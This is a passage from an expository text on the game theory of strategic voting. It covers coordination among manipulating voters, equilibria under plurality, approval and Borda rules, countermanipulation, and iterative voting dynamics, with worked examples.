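Suppose each voter gets utility 1 if their favourite wins, y if their second choice wins and 0 if c wins. If the other voter gives way with probability r, a sincere vote gives an average utility of r and giving way gives (1 − r)y. These are equal when r = y/(1 + y). For y = 0.5, each voter gives way with probability 1/3, as in the 2-approval example, but the results are much worse. Candidates a and b each win with probability 2/9, and c wins with probability 5/9. Each voter's average utility is 1/3, less than the 1/2 a voter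 gets by giving way when the other stands firm.

The chance of defeating c is 2y/(1 + y)², a formula Bhaskar derives for a game with the same payoffs. The chance approaches one half as y approaches 1, and falls towards zero as the voters care more about which of them gets their way.

Public information about the candidates can help these two voters. If a poll put a slightly ahead of b, both might decide to support a. Roger Myerson and Robert Weber argued that polls can coordinate voters in this way, and Slinko agrees that they sometimes do. A poll can't coordinate these two voters under 2-approval, where both already support b and need some fact that distinguishes one voter from the other.

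### Comparison with textbook games

Game theorists call a game of this kind a coordination game if the players need to do the same thing, as drivers do when choosing which side of the road to use, and an anti-coordination game if they need to do different things.

The 2-approval game is an anti-coordination game, since exactly one voter has to manipulate. The plurality game can be described as anti-coordination, because one voter has to be sincere and the other insincere, or as coordination, because both have to vote for the same candidate. In terms of candidates, it is the battle of the sexes, a textbook game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

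In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone retell an example from the philosopher David Lewis that is much closer to the 2-approval example. A telephone call is cut off and both people want to resume it, which requires exactly one of them to call back. If both dial, neither gets through, and if neither dials, nothing happens.

The best-known anti-coordination game is chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. The four games compare as follows, where acting means manipulating, redialling or refusing to swerve:

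| Game | Neither acts | Exactly one acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-approval election | Middle result for both | Best result for both | Worst result for both |
| Plurality election | Worst result for both | Second-best for the one who acts, best for the other | Worst result for both |
| Dropped call | Call stays cut off | Call resumes | Call stays cut off |
| Chicken | Draw | Best for the one who acts, a loss for the other | Crash, worst for both |

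In the 2-approval game, as in chicken, the worst result comes when both players act, and there is a safer fallback if neither does. But a driver in chicken wants to be the one who keeps going, while voters 1 and 2 don't care which of them manipulates, provided that only one does. The plurality game has a conflict over who manipulates but no safer fallback, because c wins whether both voters manipulate or neither does.

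The conflict affects what an announcement can achieve. If voter 1 in the 2-approval game says "I'll approve a", voter 2 has good reason to believe it, because voter 1 would gain nothing by lying. In the plurality game, voter 1 wants to announce a firm intention to vote for a so that voter 2 gives way, but voter 2 wants to do the same for b. A driver in chicken can make such a threat convincing by visibly disabling the steering wheel, but a voter with a secret ballot has no similar way to convince the other voter.

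### Conventions and earlier votes

Lewis recalled that in Oberlin, where he grew up, the original caller called back when a phone call was cut off. This convention works because both people know who called first. Two voters with the same ranking could similarly use any visible difference between them to decide who manipulates, such as who is older or whose name comes first in the alphabet. Each rule would work if both voters expected it, but the game itself gives them no reason to expect one over another.

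If the same people vote repeatedly, differences in their earlier ballots can help them coordinate. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) study repeated games between players with identical preferences and give examples in which the players use precedents to coordinate. Bhaskar explains the idea with a game played twice, in which the two players succeed if they choose different actions.

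In the first round each player tosses a coin, and they choose different actions half the time. If they do, they can repeat those actions in the second round and be sure of success. If not, they toss coins again. This raises the chance of success in the second round from 1/2 to 3/4. In the 2-approval election, if b won, both voters would know that exactly one of them had manipulated, and each would know from their own ballot which one.

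Bhaskar objects that the players could equally well swap actions after a success, and that this also gives them a 3/4 chance of succeeding in the second round. If one player repeats and the other swaps, they choose the same action and fail, and their chance in the second round falls to 1/4. Players who cannot choose between the two conventions are as likely to clash as to agree, so their average chance is 1/2, the same as if they had forgotten the first round.

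The objection assumes that players can distinguish two strategies only by their payoffs. Real voters would probably find repeating the previous result more natural than reversing it. The economist Thomas Schelling found that people facing such choices often pick the same obvious option, and so coordinate much more often than they would by choosing at random.

A conflict of interest can make the choice of convention easier. Suppose voters 1 and 2 in the plurality example face the same election twice and care equally about both. They could agree that whoever gives way successfully the first time does so again, or that they take turns. Under the first convention, each has a stronger reason to stand firm at the start. Bhaskar's method, with a second choice worth 0.5, gives them a 41% chance of defeating c in the first election. Under turn-taking, it doesn't matter who gives way first, and the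 chance is 50%, compared with 44% when there is only one election. Both voters therefore prefer to take turns. Voters who agree on the winner have no such reason to prefer one convention to the other.

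## What happens when several manipulations combine

In the 2-approval and Borda examples, two manipulations together elected the candidate whom both manipulators ranked last. In the plurality example, they cancelled out. In some other cases, both voters do better than if only one had manipulated. Elkind, Grandi and two co-authors worked out the possibilities with a general theory of games in which only the manipulators are players.

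### Games in which only manipulators play

Given a voting rule and a profile of true rankings, the theory treats the manipulators at that profile as players and assumes everyone else votes sincerely. Each player can cast a sincere ballot or a manipulative vote, and cares only about who wins. Elkind and colleagues count only the manipulative votes that elect the best candidate the voter could elect by changing only their own ballot. A voter who could elect either their second or their third choice therefore considers only the manipulative votes that elect the second.

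Players may consider only some of these ballots. There may be too many to find, an algorithm that looks for a manipulative vote may return only one, or a voter may want to change their ballot as little as possible. Grandi and colleagues assume that everyone knows which ballots each voter is considering, but not which one the voter will cast. This is a stronger assumption than that everyone knows one another's rankings, because a ranking doesn't reveal whether someone is willing to vote insincerely.

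Limiting the players in this way leaves only two of the 16 equilibria in the 2-approval election, and b wins in both. The eight equilibria that elect a and the one that elects c disappear because each requires voter 4 to approve a.

Limiting which voters are players can also add equilibria. In the plurality election where a, b, d and w have one vote each and w wins the tie, voter 1 can elect b while voter 2 stays sincere. This is an equilibrium if only voters 1 and 2 are players, but not if voter 4 is a player too, because voter 4 would gain by switching to w.

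Slinko defends the restriction by arguing that a unanimous vote for everyone's last choice results from letting voters cast ballots that no sensible person would cast, not from a fault in Nash equilibrium. Slinko regards attempts to repair the equilibrium concept as futile. But the restriction also excludes some sensible ballots, such as voter 4's vote for w. Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, in *Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games* (2015), reply that people may think about strategy only when they could gain by manipulating. That is plausible for casual voters, but less so for voters who fear what others are about to do.

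### The six kinds of two-voter game

If two voters can each vote sincerely or cast one manipulative ballot, there are four combinations of ballots. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes a diagram of voting games in which an arrow runs from one combination to another whenever a single voter gains by making that change. The equilibria are the combinations that no arrow leaves.

Each manipulator by definition gains by manipulating alone, so two arrows always lead away from the sincere profile, one for each voter. Once one voter has manipulated, the other may gain, lose or leave the winner unchanged by joining in, and this determines the remaining arrows.

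With three possibilities for each voter, there are nine cases. In three of them both voters are in the same position. The other six form pairs that differ only in which voter we call voter 1. This leaves six kinds of game:

| Voter 1, by joining voter 2 | Voter 2, by joining voter 1 | Pure equilibria | Winners in those equilibria | Possible under plurality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Gains | 1: both manipulate | One | No |
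| Loses | Loses | 2: either voter alone | Same or different | Yes |
| No change | No change | 3: either voter alone, or both | Same | Yes |
| No change | Gains | 2: voter 2 alone, or both | Same | Yes |
| No change | Loses | 2: either voter alone | Different | Yes |
| Gains | Loses | 1: voter 1 alone | One | No |

Each of these games has a pure equilibrium. When only one voter manipulates, the combination can fail to be an equilibrium only if the other voter would gain by manipulating too. If each voter would gain by manipulating when the other does, neither wants to stop once both are manipulating, so that combination is an equilibrium.

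The fourth column follows from rankings having no ties, which means a voter is indifferent to joining in only if it leaves the winner unchanged. If both voters are indifferent, the same candidate wins in all three equilibria. If voter 1 is indifferent but voter 2 loses by joining, the two equilibria have different winners, because the candidate who wins when voter 2 manipulates alone also wins when both manipulate, and voter 2 prefers the candidate who wins when voter 1 manipulates alone.

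All three examples in which two voters could each change the winner are of the kind where both lose if both manipulate. This classification is deliberately coarse. Fraser and Kilgour, cited by Elkind and colleagues, distinguish 724 games with two players and two actions each by comparing all four outcomes for both players.

### Which kinds plurality can produce

Elkind and colleagues show that plurality produces only four of the six kinds. Let w be the sincere winner, and suppose voter 1 can elect x and voter 2 can elect y. If both manipulate, only x and y gain votes, so the winner must be w, x or y.

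If x and y are the same candidate, that candidate still wins when both voters manipulate, so joining in changes nothing. If they are different and x wins when both manipulate, voter 2's joining in changed nothing, and if y wins, voter 1's changed nothing. The only other possible winner is w, and w can win only if each voter took a vote away from the other's target. Each voter could only take a vote away from their own favourite, so both lose by joining in. Plurality therefore rules out the kind in which both voters gain by joining in and the kind in which one gains and the other loses.

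A three-voter example shows that an equilibrium between manipulators can still be bad. Ties go to b, then c, then a, then d.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | d | a | c |
| Second choice | a | b | a |
| Third choice | b | d | b |
| Fourth choice | c | c | d |

Sincere voting gives a, c and d one vote each, and c wins the tie. Voter 1 can elect a by voting for a. Voter 2 can elect b by voting for b, because b wins the resulting tie with c and d. If both manipulate, a, b and c tie and b wins.

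Voter 1 manipulating alone is an equilibrium, and so is voter 2 manipulating alone. The first elects a and the second elects b, although all three voters prefer a to b. In the second, voter 1 cannot improve the result by switching to a, because voter 2 no longer votes for a. So even when only manipulators are players, an equilibrium can elect one candidate when everyone prefers another.

### Two elections under Borda

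Borda can produce all six kinds. In one of Elkind and colleagues' examples, two voters rank the candidates d, b, c, a, e and two others rank them a, c, e, b, d, with ties broken alphabetically. The first two voters can manipulate by voting b, d, c, e, a. This moves a from fourth place to last, but it also swaps b and d at the top:

| Ballots | a | b | c | d | e | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
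| All sincere | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | a, on the tie-break |
| One voter manipulates | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 5 | c |
| Both manipulate | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | b, on the tie-break |

If one of the two voters manipulates, their third choice wins instead of their fourth. If both do, their second choice wins, whom neither could have elected alone. Each voter gains by manipulating whether or not the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to manipulate.

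The other kind that plurality cannot produce needs only two voters under Borda. Voter 1 ranks four candidates c, b, d, a and voter 2 ranks them a, b, c, d. Ties are again broken alphabetically. Each voter's manipulation moves d up to second place, and voter 2's also moves c, voter 1's favourite, to last:

| Ballots | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sincere | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | b, on the tie-break |
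| Voter 1 votes c, d, b, a | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | c |
| Voter 2 votes a, d, b, c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | a, on the tie-break |
| Both do so | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | d |

If both voters manipulate, d wins, because each used d to push down the others. Voter 2 ranks d last, so when voter 1 manipulates, voter 2 would rather vote sincerely and let c win. Voter 1 does better by manipulating in either case. If voter 2 is sincere, manipulating elects c, voter 1's favourite. If voter 2 manipulates, it elects d instead of a, whom voter 1 ranks last. In the only equilibrium, voter 1 manipulates, voter 2 votes sincerely, and c wins.

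### A prisoner's dilemma between voters

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. In a voting version, each voter must gain by manipulating even when the other does, so, as Elkind and colleagues note, it cannot arise under plurality. It can arise under 2-approval, and a small change to the rankings in an example from Grandi and colleagues produces it.

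Voter 1 approves x and y, voter 2 approves z and t, and voter 3 approves c and d. Every approved candidate has one point, so c wins the alphabetical tie-break. After their first two choices, voter 1 ranks a, c, w, b, and voter 2 ranks b, c, w, a.

| | Voter 2 approves z and t (sincere) | Voter 2 approves b and w |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1 approves x and y (sincere)** | c | b |
| **Voter 1 approves a and w** | a | w |

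Both voters prefer c to w, but each gains by manipulating, whatever the other does. This dilemma arises because both approve w, though neither needs to. If voter 1 instead approved x and a, and voter 2 approved z and b, then a would win whenever voter 1 manipulated, and the dilemma would disappear.

### Many manipulators under plurality

With more than two manipulators a pure equilibrium may not exist, but plurality always has one. Under plurality each manipulator has in effect only one manipulative vote, which is a vote for the best candidate they could elect alone. Among all the candidates whom some manipulator could elect, let p be the one with the most sincere votes, with ties going to the earlier candidate in the fixed order. Suppose that one of p's potential supporters votes for p and everyone else votes sincerely. Then p wins, and no player gains by changing:

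- The voter who switched to p could only bring back the sincere winner, whom they like less.
- A manipulator whose favourite is p already has the best result.
- Any other manipulator would add a vote to p or to a candidate who was behind p. Since p has also gained a vote, p stays ahead.

There may be many other equilibria. If three manipulators would all switch to the same candidate, all three doing so is an equilibrium, because the candidate would still win if one of them returned to a sincere vote. If several candidates each have three such supporters, any of these candidates can win in equilibrium.

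### Promoters and demoters

Under k-approval, a manipulator can elect a candidate x instead of the sincere winner w in one of two ways. If they don't sincerely approve x, they don't approve w either, since they rank w below x, so they can only add a point to x. If they already approve x, they can only take a point from w. Grandi and colleagues call these two types of manipulator promoters and demoters, respectively. Under plurality, all manipulators are promoters. Voters 1 and 2 in the four-voter election are demoters.

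The number of candidates each voter approves limits how much demoters can disagree about who should win. A demoter who wants x to win must take a point from w and from every candidate who would otherwise beat x once w has dropped back. They can do this only if they sincerely approve all of those candidates as well as x. Under 2-approval, a demoter sincerely approves only x and w, so all demoters must want the same winner. Under 3-approval they can want at most two different winners, and under 4-approval at most three.

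This makes 2-approval fairly easy to analyse. If there are promoters, the plurality argument works as long as one of them can add a point to the strongest candidate without helping anyone else. If there are only demoters, one of them can elect the candidate they all want.

The proviso matters because a promoter under 2-approval can add two new names to the ballot. Grandi and colleagues call a promoter's ballot sound if the promoter prefers every other newly approved candidate to the one they are trying to elect. They prove that a pure equilibrium exists if every voter who considers electing a candidate also considers a sound ballot for doing so. In their 2015 paper, Elkind and colleagues similarly assume that each manipulator considers at least one ballot that makes as few changes as possible.

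A three-voter game from Grandi and colleagues shows what can happen without such a condition. Ties go to the earliest candidate in the order n, a, m, x, b, c, d, e, f. Voter 1 always approves a and b, and a wins if everyone votes sincerely.

| | Ranking | Ballots considered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 2 | c, d, n, m, x, b, a, e, f | c and d (sincere); n and m; n and x |
| Voter 3 | e, f, b, m, x, n, a, c, d | e and f (sincere); b and m; b and x |

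If voter 3 approves b along with m or x, then b has 2 points and wins, unless voter 2 has approved the same extra candidate. That candidate then also has 2 points and beats b on the tie-break. Voter 2 prefers both m and x to b, so voter 2 wants to approve the same extra candidate as voter 3, while voter 3 wants to approve a different one. For any pair of ballots, one voter gains by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium.

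Voter 3 could end this by approving e and b, which is a sound ballot. Candidate b would then have 2 points, and nothing on voter 2's list could stop b from winning. Any such example needs at least three voters, because Grandi and colleagues prove that every 2-approval game of this type with only two voters in the election has a pure equilibrium.

### Three approvals and four

Elkind and colleagues prove that an election under 3-approval may lack a pure equilibrium even when every manipulative vote under consideration makes as few changes as possible. They find that one always exists when each manipulator considers only a sincere ballot and what they call a greedy one. A greedy ballot makes as few changes as possible, and its lowest-ranked new name is as high as possible in the voter's ranking.

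Grandi and colleagues give a more precise version of the condition. A promoter must approve the new winner instead of their third choice and change nothing else. A demoter must remove as few candidates as possible and replace them with the unapproved candidates the demoter ranks highest. Grandi and colleagues call such ballots minimal, a word that the earlier paper uses for the weaker condition.

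Under 4-approval even this restriction is not enough. Grandi and colleagues give an example with six voters and eight candidates, which appears here with some of the candidates renamed. Three of the voters cannot manipulate. One of them approves w, p, e and c, and the other two approve c, d, q and r. The other three are all demoters, and they want three different winners:

| | Sincere approvals, in order | Rest of the ranking | Manipulative vote |
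|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | p, w, d, r | c, q, e, x | Replace w with c |
| Voter 2 | q, w, p, x | c, d, r, e | Replace w and p with c and d |
| Voter 3 | r, w, q, p | d, x, e, c | Replace w, q and p with d, x and e |

Sincere ballots give w, p, q and r 4 points each, c and d 3 each, and e and x 1 each. Ties go to w, p, q, r, c, d, e, x in that order, so w wins. Each manipulator can elect their favourite, but voter 3 has to remove three candidates to do it. In every one of the eight combinations, somebody gains by changing:

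| Who manipulates | Winner | Who gains by changing | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | w | Voter 1, by manipulating | p |
| Voter 1 | p | Voter 3, by manipulating | r |
| Voter 2 | q | Voter 1, by manipulating | c |
| Voter 3 | r | Voter 2, by manipulating | d |
| Voters 1 and 2 | c | Voter 2, by returning to a sincere vote | p |
| Voters 1 and 3 | r | Voter 2, by manipulating | c |
| Voters 2 and 3 | d | Voter 3, by returning to a sincere vote | q |
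| All three | c | Voter 1, by returning to a sincere vote | d |

Candidates c and d win in some combinations even though nobody is trying to elect them. The manipulators have to give the points they take from w, p and q to other candidates, and two manipulators often choose the same one. Elkind and colleagues conjecture that a pure equilibrium can also fail to exist when voters approve more than four candidates.

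A mixed equilibrium would still exist if the voters had utilities, but Grandi and colleagues use only rankings, so they leave out mixed strategies.

### Blocking someone else's manipulation

The games so far have left out countermanipulations, in which a voter who cannot gain by manipulating blocks one who can. Pattanaik (1976), in *Counter-threats and strategic manipulation under voting schemes*, is an early work on the subject. Elkind and colleagues illustrate it with six voters who use plurality, with ties broken alphabetically:

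| | Voter 1 | Voters 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 | Voter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | c | a | b | c |
| Second choice | a | b | a | b |
| Third choice | b | c | c | a |

Each candidate has two sincere votes, and a wins the tie. The only manipulator is voter 6, who can elect b by switching from c to b. Voter 1 cannot improve on a but ranks b last, and can protect a by switching from c to a:

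| | Voter 6 votes for c (sincere) | Voter 6 votes for b |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1 votes for c (sincere)** | a | b |
| **Voter 1 votes for a** | a | a |

Voting insincerely does voter 1 no harm if voter 6 is sincere, and it prevents the worst result if voter 6 manipulates. The game has two equilibria, and voter 1 votes for a in both. So a wins, as it would under sincere voting, but with three votes instead of two.

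By definition, a blocker gains from blocking if the manipulator manipulates, and cannot gain from it otherwise. The other effects of blocking vary from case to case. If there is nothing to block, the blocking vote may be harmless or may make the result worse for the blocker. A manipulator whose move has been blocked may gain, lose or see no change by returning to a sincere vote.

This gives six kinds of game, and five of them have a pure equilibrium. In the sixth, blocking hurts the blocker if the manipulator votes sincerely, and the manipulator, once blocked, gains by returning to a sincere vote. Grandi and colleagues find all six kinds under 2-approval but only two under plurality, both of which have a pure equilibrium. Slinko, however, writes that games with a blocker usually have no pure equilibrium. We can't settle this by counting kinds, because that doesn't show how often each one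 occurs.

In one example of the exception, two voters use 2-approval, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a, d, c, b, and voter 2 ranks them b, d, c, a.

| | Voter 2 approves b and d (sincere) | Voter 2 approves b and c |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1 approves a and d (sincere)** | d | a, on the tie-break |
| **Voter 1 approves a and c** | a, on the tie-break | c |

Voter 1 manipulates to elect a, and voter 2 blocks this by approving c instead of d, which elects c. Voter 1 can then elect a again by returning to the sincere ballot, so voter 2 wants to return to a sincere ballot too, which brings them back to the start.

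If each voter's utilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 from first choice to last, the only equilibrium is mixed. Voter 1 manipulates with probability 2/3 and voter 2 blocks with probability 1/3. Candidate a, voter 1's favourite and voter 2's last choice, then wins with probability 5/9, while c and d each win with probability 2/9.

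## Whether rational voters will reach an equilibrium

An election can have an equilibrium without ending in one. The argument that rational voters will reach an equilibrium depends on three assumptions:

- The voters know the voting rule and one another's rankings.
- Each voter is rational, and so casts a best response to the ballots they expect from the others.
- Each voter's expectations are correct.

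If each voter casts the ballot that is best given how they expect the others to vote, and those expectations are correct, the ballots are a Nash equilibrium. This conclusion depends mainly on the expectations being correct, and rational voters who know one another's rankings can still be wrong about one another's ballots.

### What rationality alone rules out

In the four-voter election under 2-approval, voter 1's best ballot depends on what voter 2 does, so either ballot is rational given some expectation.

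Suppose both voters manipulate and elect a, their last choice. Voter 1 manipulated because they expected voter 2 to vote sincerely. That expectation was reasonable, since a sincere vote is voter 2's best response if voter 2 expects voter 1 to manipulate. Voter 2 could reasonably expect that, since manipulating is voter 1's best response if voter 1 expects voter 2 to vote sincerely. This reasoning can repeat forever without either voter supposing that the other is irrational. The same reasoning with the names swapped explains voter 2's ballot, and similar reasoning explains why both might vote sincerely.

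All four combinations are therefore compatible with common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In separate 1984 papers, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce called strategies that are compatible with it rationalizable. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players that gives weight only to their rationalizable strategies.

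If all four voters may cast any of their three ballots, the test rules out nothing. Suppose a voter expects the other three to approve a, two of them to approve b as well, and the third to approve c as well. Then a wins whatever this voter does, so any ballot is a best response. The same is true for every voter, so every ballot is rationalizable, as are all 81 combinations of ballots.

### What voters would have to know

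*Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that two players' conjectures, meaning their beliefs about what the other will do, form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know the other's conjecture. On this reading, a mixed strategy describes one player's uncertainty about another, and nobody has to choose at random.

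Suppose voter 1 thinks voter 2 might manipulate. Voter 1 knows that voter 2 is rational and knows how voter 2 expects voter 1 to vote, so manipulating must be a best response to that expectation. The same is true of every ballot that either voter thinks the other might cast.

Suppose voters 1 and 2 are rational and know each other's conjectures about how the other will vote. They can't both be certain that the other will vote sincerely, because voter 1 would then know that voter 2 expects a sincere ballot, and so would expect voter 2 to manipulate. Only three pairs of conjectures are possible. In two of them, both voters are certain which one of them will manipulate. In the third, each thinks the other will manipulate with the probability from the mixed equilibrium, which is 1/3 if c is worth half as much to them as b.

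With these last conjectures, both voters are indifferent between their two ballots, so both might manipulate and elect a. Their ballots would then not be an equilibrium, even though all the conditions of the theorem would hold, because the theorem guarantees only that the conjectures form an equilibrium.

With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have learned different things, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. According to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023), several later authors showed that somewhat weaker forms of common knowledge are enough.

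The theorem doesn't explain how players would come to know one another's conjectures. *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* (Ismail, 2022) makes the same point about the common prior. It also proves that in some games players can't know both that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs are correct, because the two are logically inconsistent. The two are always consistent in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, but that result doesn't cover voters 1 and 2, who want the same winner.

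### Learning from earlier votes

Elkind and colleagues accept that people who have played a game often enough, or played similar games, can often learn to play an equilibrium. But they point out that most votes have only imperfect precedents, or none, because a new election usually has new candidates and different voters in a position to manipulate. They also doubt that voters could work out an equilibrium by reasoning alone, except in very simple elections, because there are too many voters to reason about.

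Even exact repetition may not help two voters who think alike. Suppose voters 1 and 2 face the same election again and again. Each assumes that the other will manipulate as often as they have in the past, and votes sincerely the first time and whenever indifferent. If c is worth 0.5 to them, each manipulates when the other has done so less than a third of the time:

| Election | How often the other has manipulated | What both do | Winner |
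|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No record | Vote sincerely | c |
| 2 | 0 out of 1 | Manipulate | a |
| 3 | 1 out of 2 | Vote sincerely | c |
| 4 | 1 out of 3 | Vote sincerely | c |
| 5 | 1 out of 4 | Manipulate | a |
| 6 | 2 out of 5 | Vote sincerely | c |

The pattern continues, with c winning two elections out of three and a winning the other. Each voter's estimate approaches 1/3, as in the mixed equilibrium, but b never wins. The voters average 0.33 per election, but would average 0.5 if they always voted sincerely. The pattern would end if they ever cast different ballots, because each would then have reason to cast the same ballot again, but nothing in this way of learning makes their ballots differ.

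### Public draws and focal points

The two voters could agree to toss a coin in public, with voter 1 manipulating on heads and voter 2 on tails. Neither then gains by ignoring the result if the other follows it. Candidate b always wins, and each voter is equally likely to be the one who manipulates.

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a random device recommends a strategy to each player, and no player gains by disregarding the recommendation when the others follow theirs. Unlike in a mixed equilibrium, the players' choices don't have to be independent. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) restates Aumann's 1987 theorem that common knowledge of rationality and a common prior lead to correlated equilibrium, or to Nash equilibrium if the prior treats the players' choices as independent.

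A coin toss would help even more in the plurality election where the two manipulators want different winners. If a second choice is worth 0.5, each voter averages 0.75 with the coin and 0.33 in the mixed equilibrium. But somebody has to organise the toss, and the voters have to know beforehand who the manipulators are. That is feasible for four friends choosing a restaurant, but much less so for a large electorate.

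Without a draw, voters might rely on a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main railway station. This works because both do the same obvious thing, whereas voters 1 and 2 need to do different things. If sincere voting is the obvious choice, both vote sincerely and c wins.

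### Changing ballots one at a time

Voters who can see the current ballots and change their own don't need to predict how others will vote. In iterative voting, voters announce their ballots and then change them one at a time, as people can in an online poll that shows the votes so far. The process ends when nobody wants to change their ballot, and the ballots are then a Nash equilibrium.

In the four-voter election, if voters 1 and 2 both start with sincere ballots, the first to move approves a instead of c. Candidate b then wins, and no voter gains by changing a ballot again. If both have already manipulated, the first to move returns to a sincere ballot, and b also wins. Taking turns determines which of the two voters manipulates, which their rankings alone cannot do.

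Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016), in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, extend a 2010 paper of theirs that started this line of research. They prove that voters always reach an equilibrium under these conditions:

- The rule is plurality, all votes count equally, and a fixed order settles ties.
- Voters change their ballots one at a time, in any order.
- Each change gives the voter a better winner, and the voter votes for that winner.

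Whatever ballots they start with, n voters choosing among m candidates change their ballots at most m²n² times in total, or mn times if they start with sincere ballots. For ten voters and five candidates, that is at most 2,500 changes, or 50 from sincere ballots.

When voters start by voting sincerely, the proof relies on every change moving a vote from a losing candidate to the new winner, so the winning score never falls. The old and new winners both have at least the old winning score, so one extra vote can't make the deserted candidate win. Meir and colleagues show that this stays true after every later change, so voters never return to a candidate whom someone has deserted.

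The process can go on forever without the condition that voters vote for the new winner. For example, suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them c, b, a, and a third voter always votes for a. Ties go to a, then b, then c.

| Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | c | a, on the tie-break | Voter 2 switches to b |
| b | b | b | Voter 1 switches to c |
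| c | b | a, on the tie-break | Voter 2 switches to c |
| c | c | c | Voter 1 switches to b, which restores the first row |

Voter 1 keeps electing candidate a by taking a vote away from whoever is winning. If voter 1 voted for a instead, the process would stop.

Unequal votes can also cause cycles, even when voters only switch to a candidate who then wins. Meir and colleagues give an example with three voters whose votes count once, twice and three times. Candidates a, b, c and d start with 0, 1, 2 and 3 fixed votes, and the three voters, in the same order, rank them c, d, b, a; b, c, a, d; and a, b, c, d. If all three vote sincerely, every candidate has 3 votes. After six changes, two by each voter, the ballots are back where they started. If ties are broken at random, voters always reach an equilibrium from sincere ballots, but not from every starting point.

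Few other voting rules share this property. According to *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024), the only other rule that awards points by position and guarantees an equilibrium is veto, under which each voter votes against one candidate. With three candidates, 2-approval is equivalent to veto, so the guarantee covers the four-voter election. With more candidates, 2-approval can have starting points from which no series of improving changes leads to an equilibrium. The same is true of Borda. Meir and colleagues note that the known examples have only two voters, and that elections with more voters may reach an equilibrium more reliably.

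Voters' interests can still conflict when they take turns. In the plurality election where voter 1 wants a and voter 2 wants b, whoever moves first gives way and elects the other's favourite, so each would rather wait. The theorem assumes that voters look only at the immediate effect of changing their vote, so they never hold out for a better result.

### When everyone responds to the same poll

In a campaign, all voters see a new poll at about the same time. If voters 1 and 2 respond to the sincere result together, both manipulate and a wins. If they then respond to that result together, both return to sincere ballots and c wins. The winner keeps alternating between c and a, and b never wins.

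In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) study this process under plurality, with ties broken at random. After each poll, every voter casts the ballot that would be best if each of the other ballots had a tiny chance of changing. If voters start with sincere ballots and the top two candidates each lead all the others by at least four votes, then after one revision every voter supports whichever of the two they prefer, and nobody wants to change again. With three candidates, a lead of two votes is enough, or a lead of one if the gap between the top two is even.

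Closer races can take longer. In one of their examples with nine voters, four rank the candidates a, b, c, three rank them b, a, c but barely prefer b to a, and two rank them c, b, a:

| Poll | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere ballots | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| After one revision | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| After two revisions | 4 | 5 | 0 |

In the first revision, c's supporters switch to b, while b's supporters see c close behind and switch to a. Once c has no votes, b's supporters switch back to b, b wins, and no one changes their vote again.

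Some elections never reach an equilibrium when several voters can change their ballots at once. In the simplest case, two of four voters support a, one supports b and one supports c, and the supporters of b and c both rank a last. Each of them switches to the other's candidate to create a tie with a, but because they switch at the same time, a still leads, and they swap again in every round. With six voters, the poll can go from 2, 2, 2 to 1, 1, 4 to 0, 0, 6 and back again. Cycles can be longer in larger electorates, and in one with 27 voters, the poll repeats every five rounds and the ballots every ten.

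These cycles occur only when the first poll has a near-tie for second place. If voters' preferences are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the chance that votes have not settled after one revision shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters. Cycles can still matter in a small committee, as the four-voter election shows.

### Voters who are unsure of the scores

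Exact knowledge of the scores causes a different problem in large electorates, because a single vote almost never changes the result. Suppose a poll of 100 voters gives a 45 votes, b 40 and c 15. A supporter of c who prefers b to a can't change the winner by switching to b. These ballots are already an equilibrium, so no one changes their vote under iterative voting, though many real voters would abandon c.

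*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) assumes instead that voters don't fully trust the poll. Each voter considers every set of scores within some distance of the published ones, without assigning them probabilities. One candidate locally dominates another if voting for the first is at least as good as voting for the second under all of these scores, and better under some. A voter changes their ballot only if another candidate locally dominates their current choice.

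Suppose c's supporter thinks that each score could be wrong by up to 10 votes. Then c has at most 25 votes and a has at least 35, so c can't win, but a and b might tie. Voting for b therefore locally dominates voting for c. A voter who allows for errors of 20 votes thinks that c might win with 35, and stays with c. In general, a voter who thinks their candidate can't win moves to their favourite among the possible winners, as long as there are at least two.

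Meir and colleagues prove that n voters choosing among m candidates reach an equilibrium in at most n(m − 1) changes of vote if they are all equally unsure, start with sincere ballots and move one at a time. Under these conditions, the set of possible winners can only shrink, and voters only move to candidates they like less. In simulations, voters also reached an equilibrium from random starting ballots. At the level of uncertainty that produced the most strategic voting, 75% to 85% of the starting points led to the same winner.

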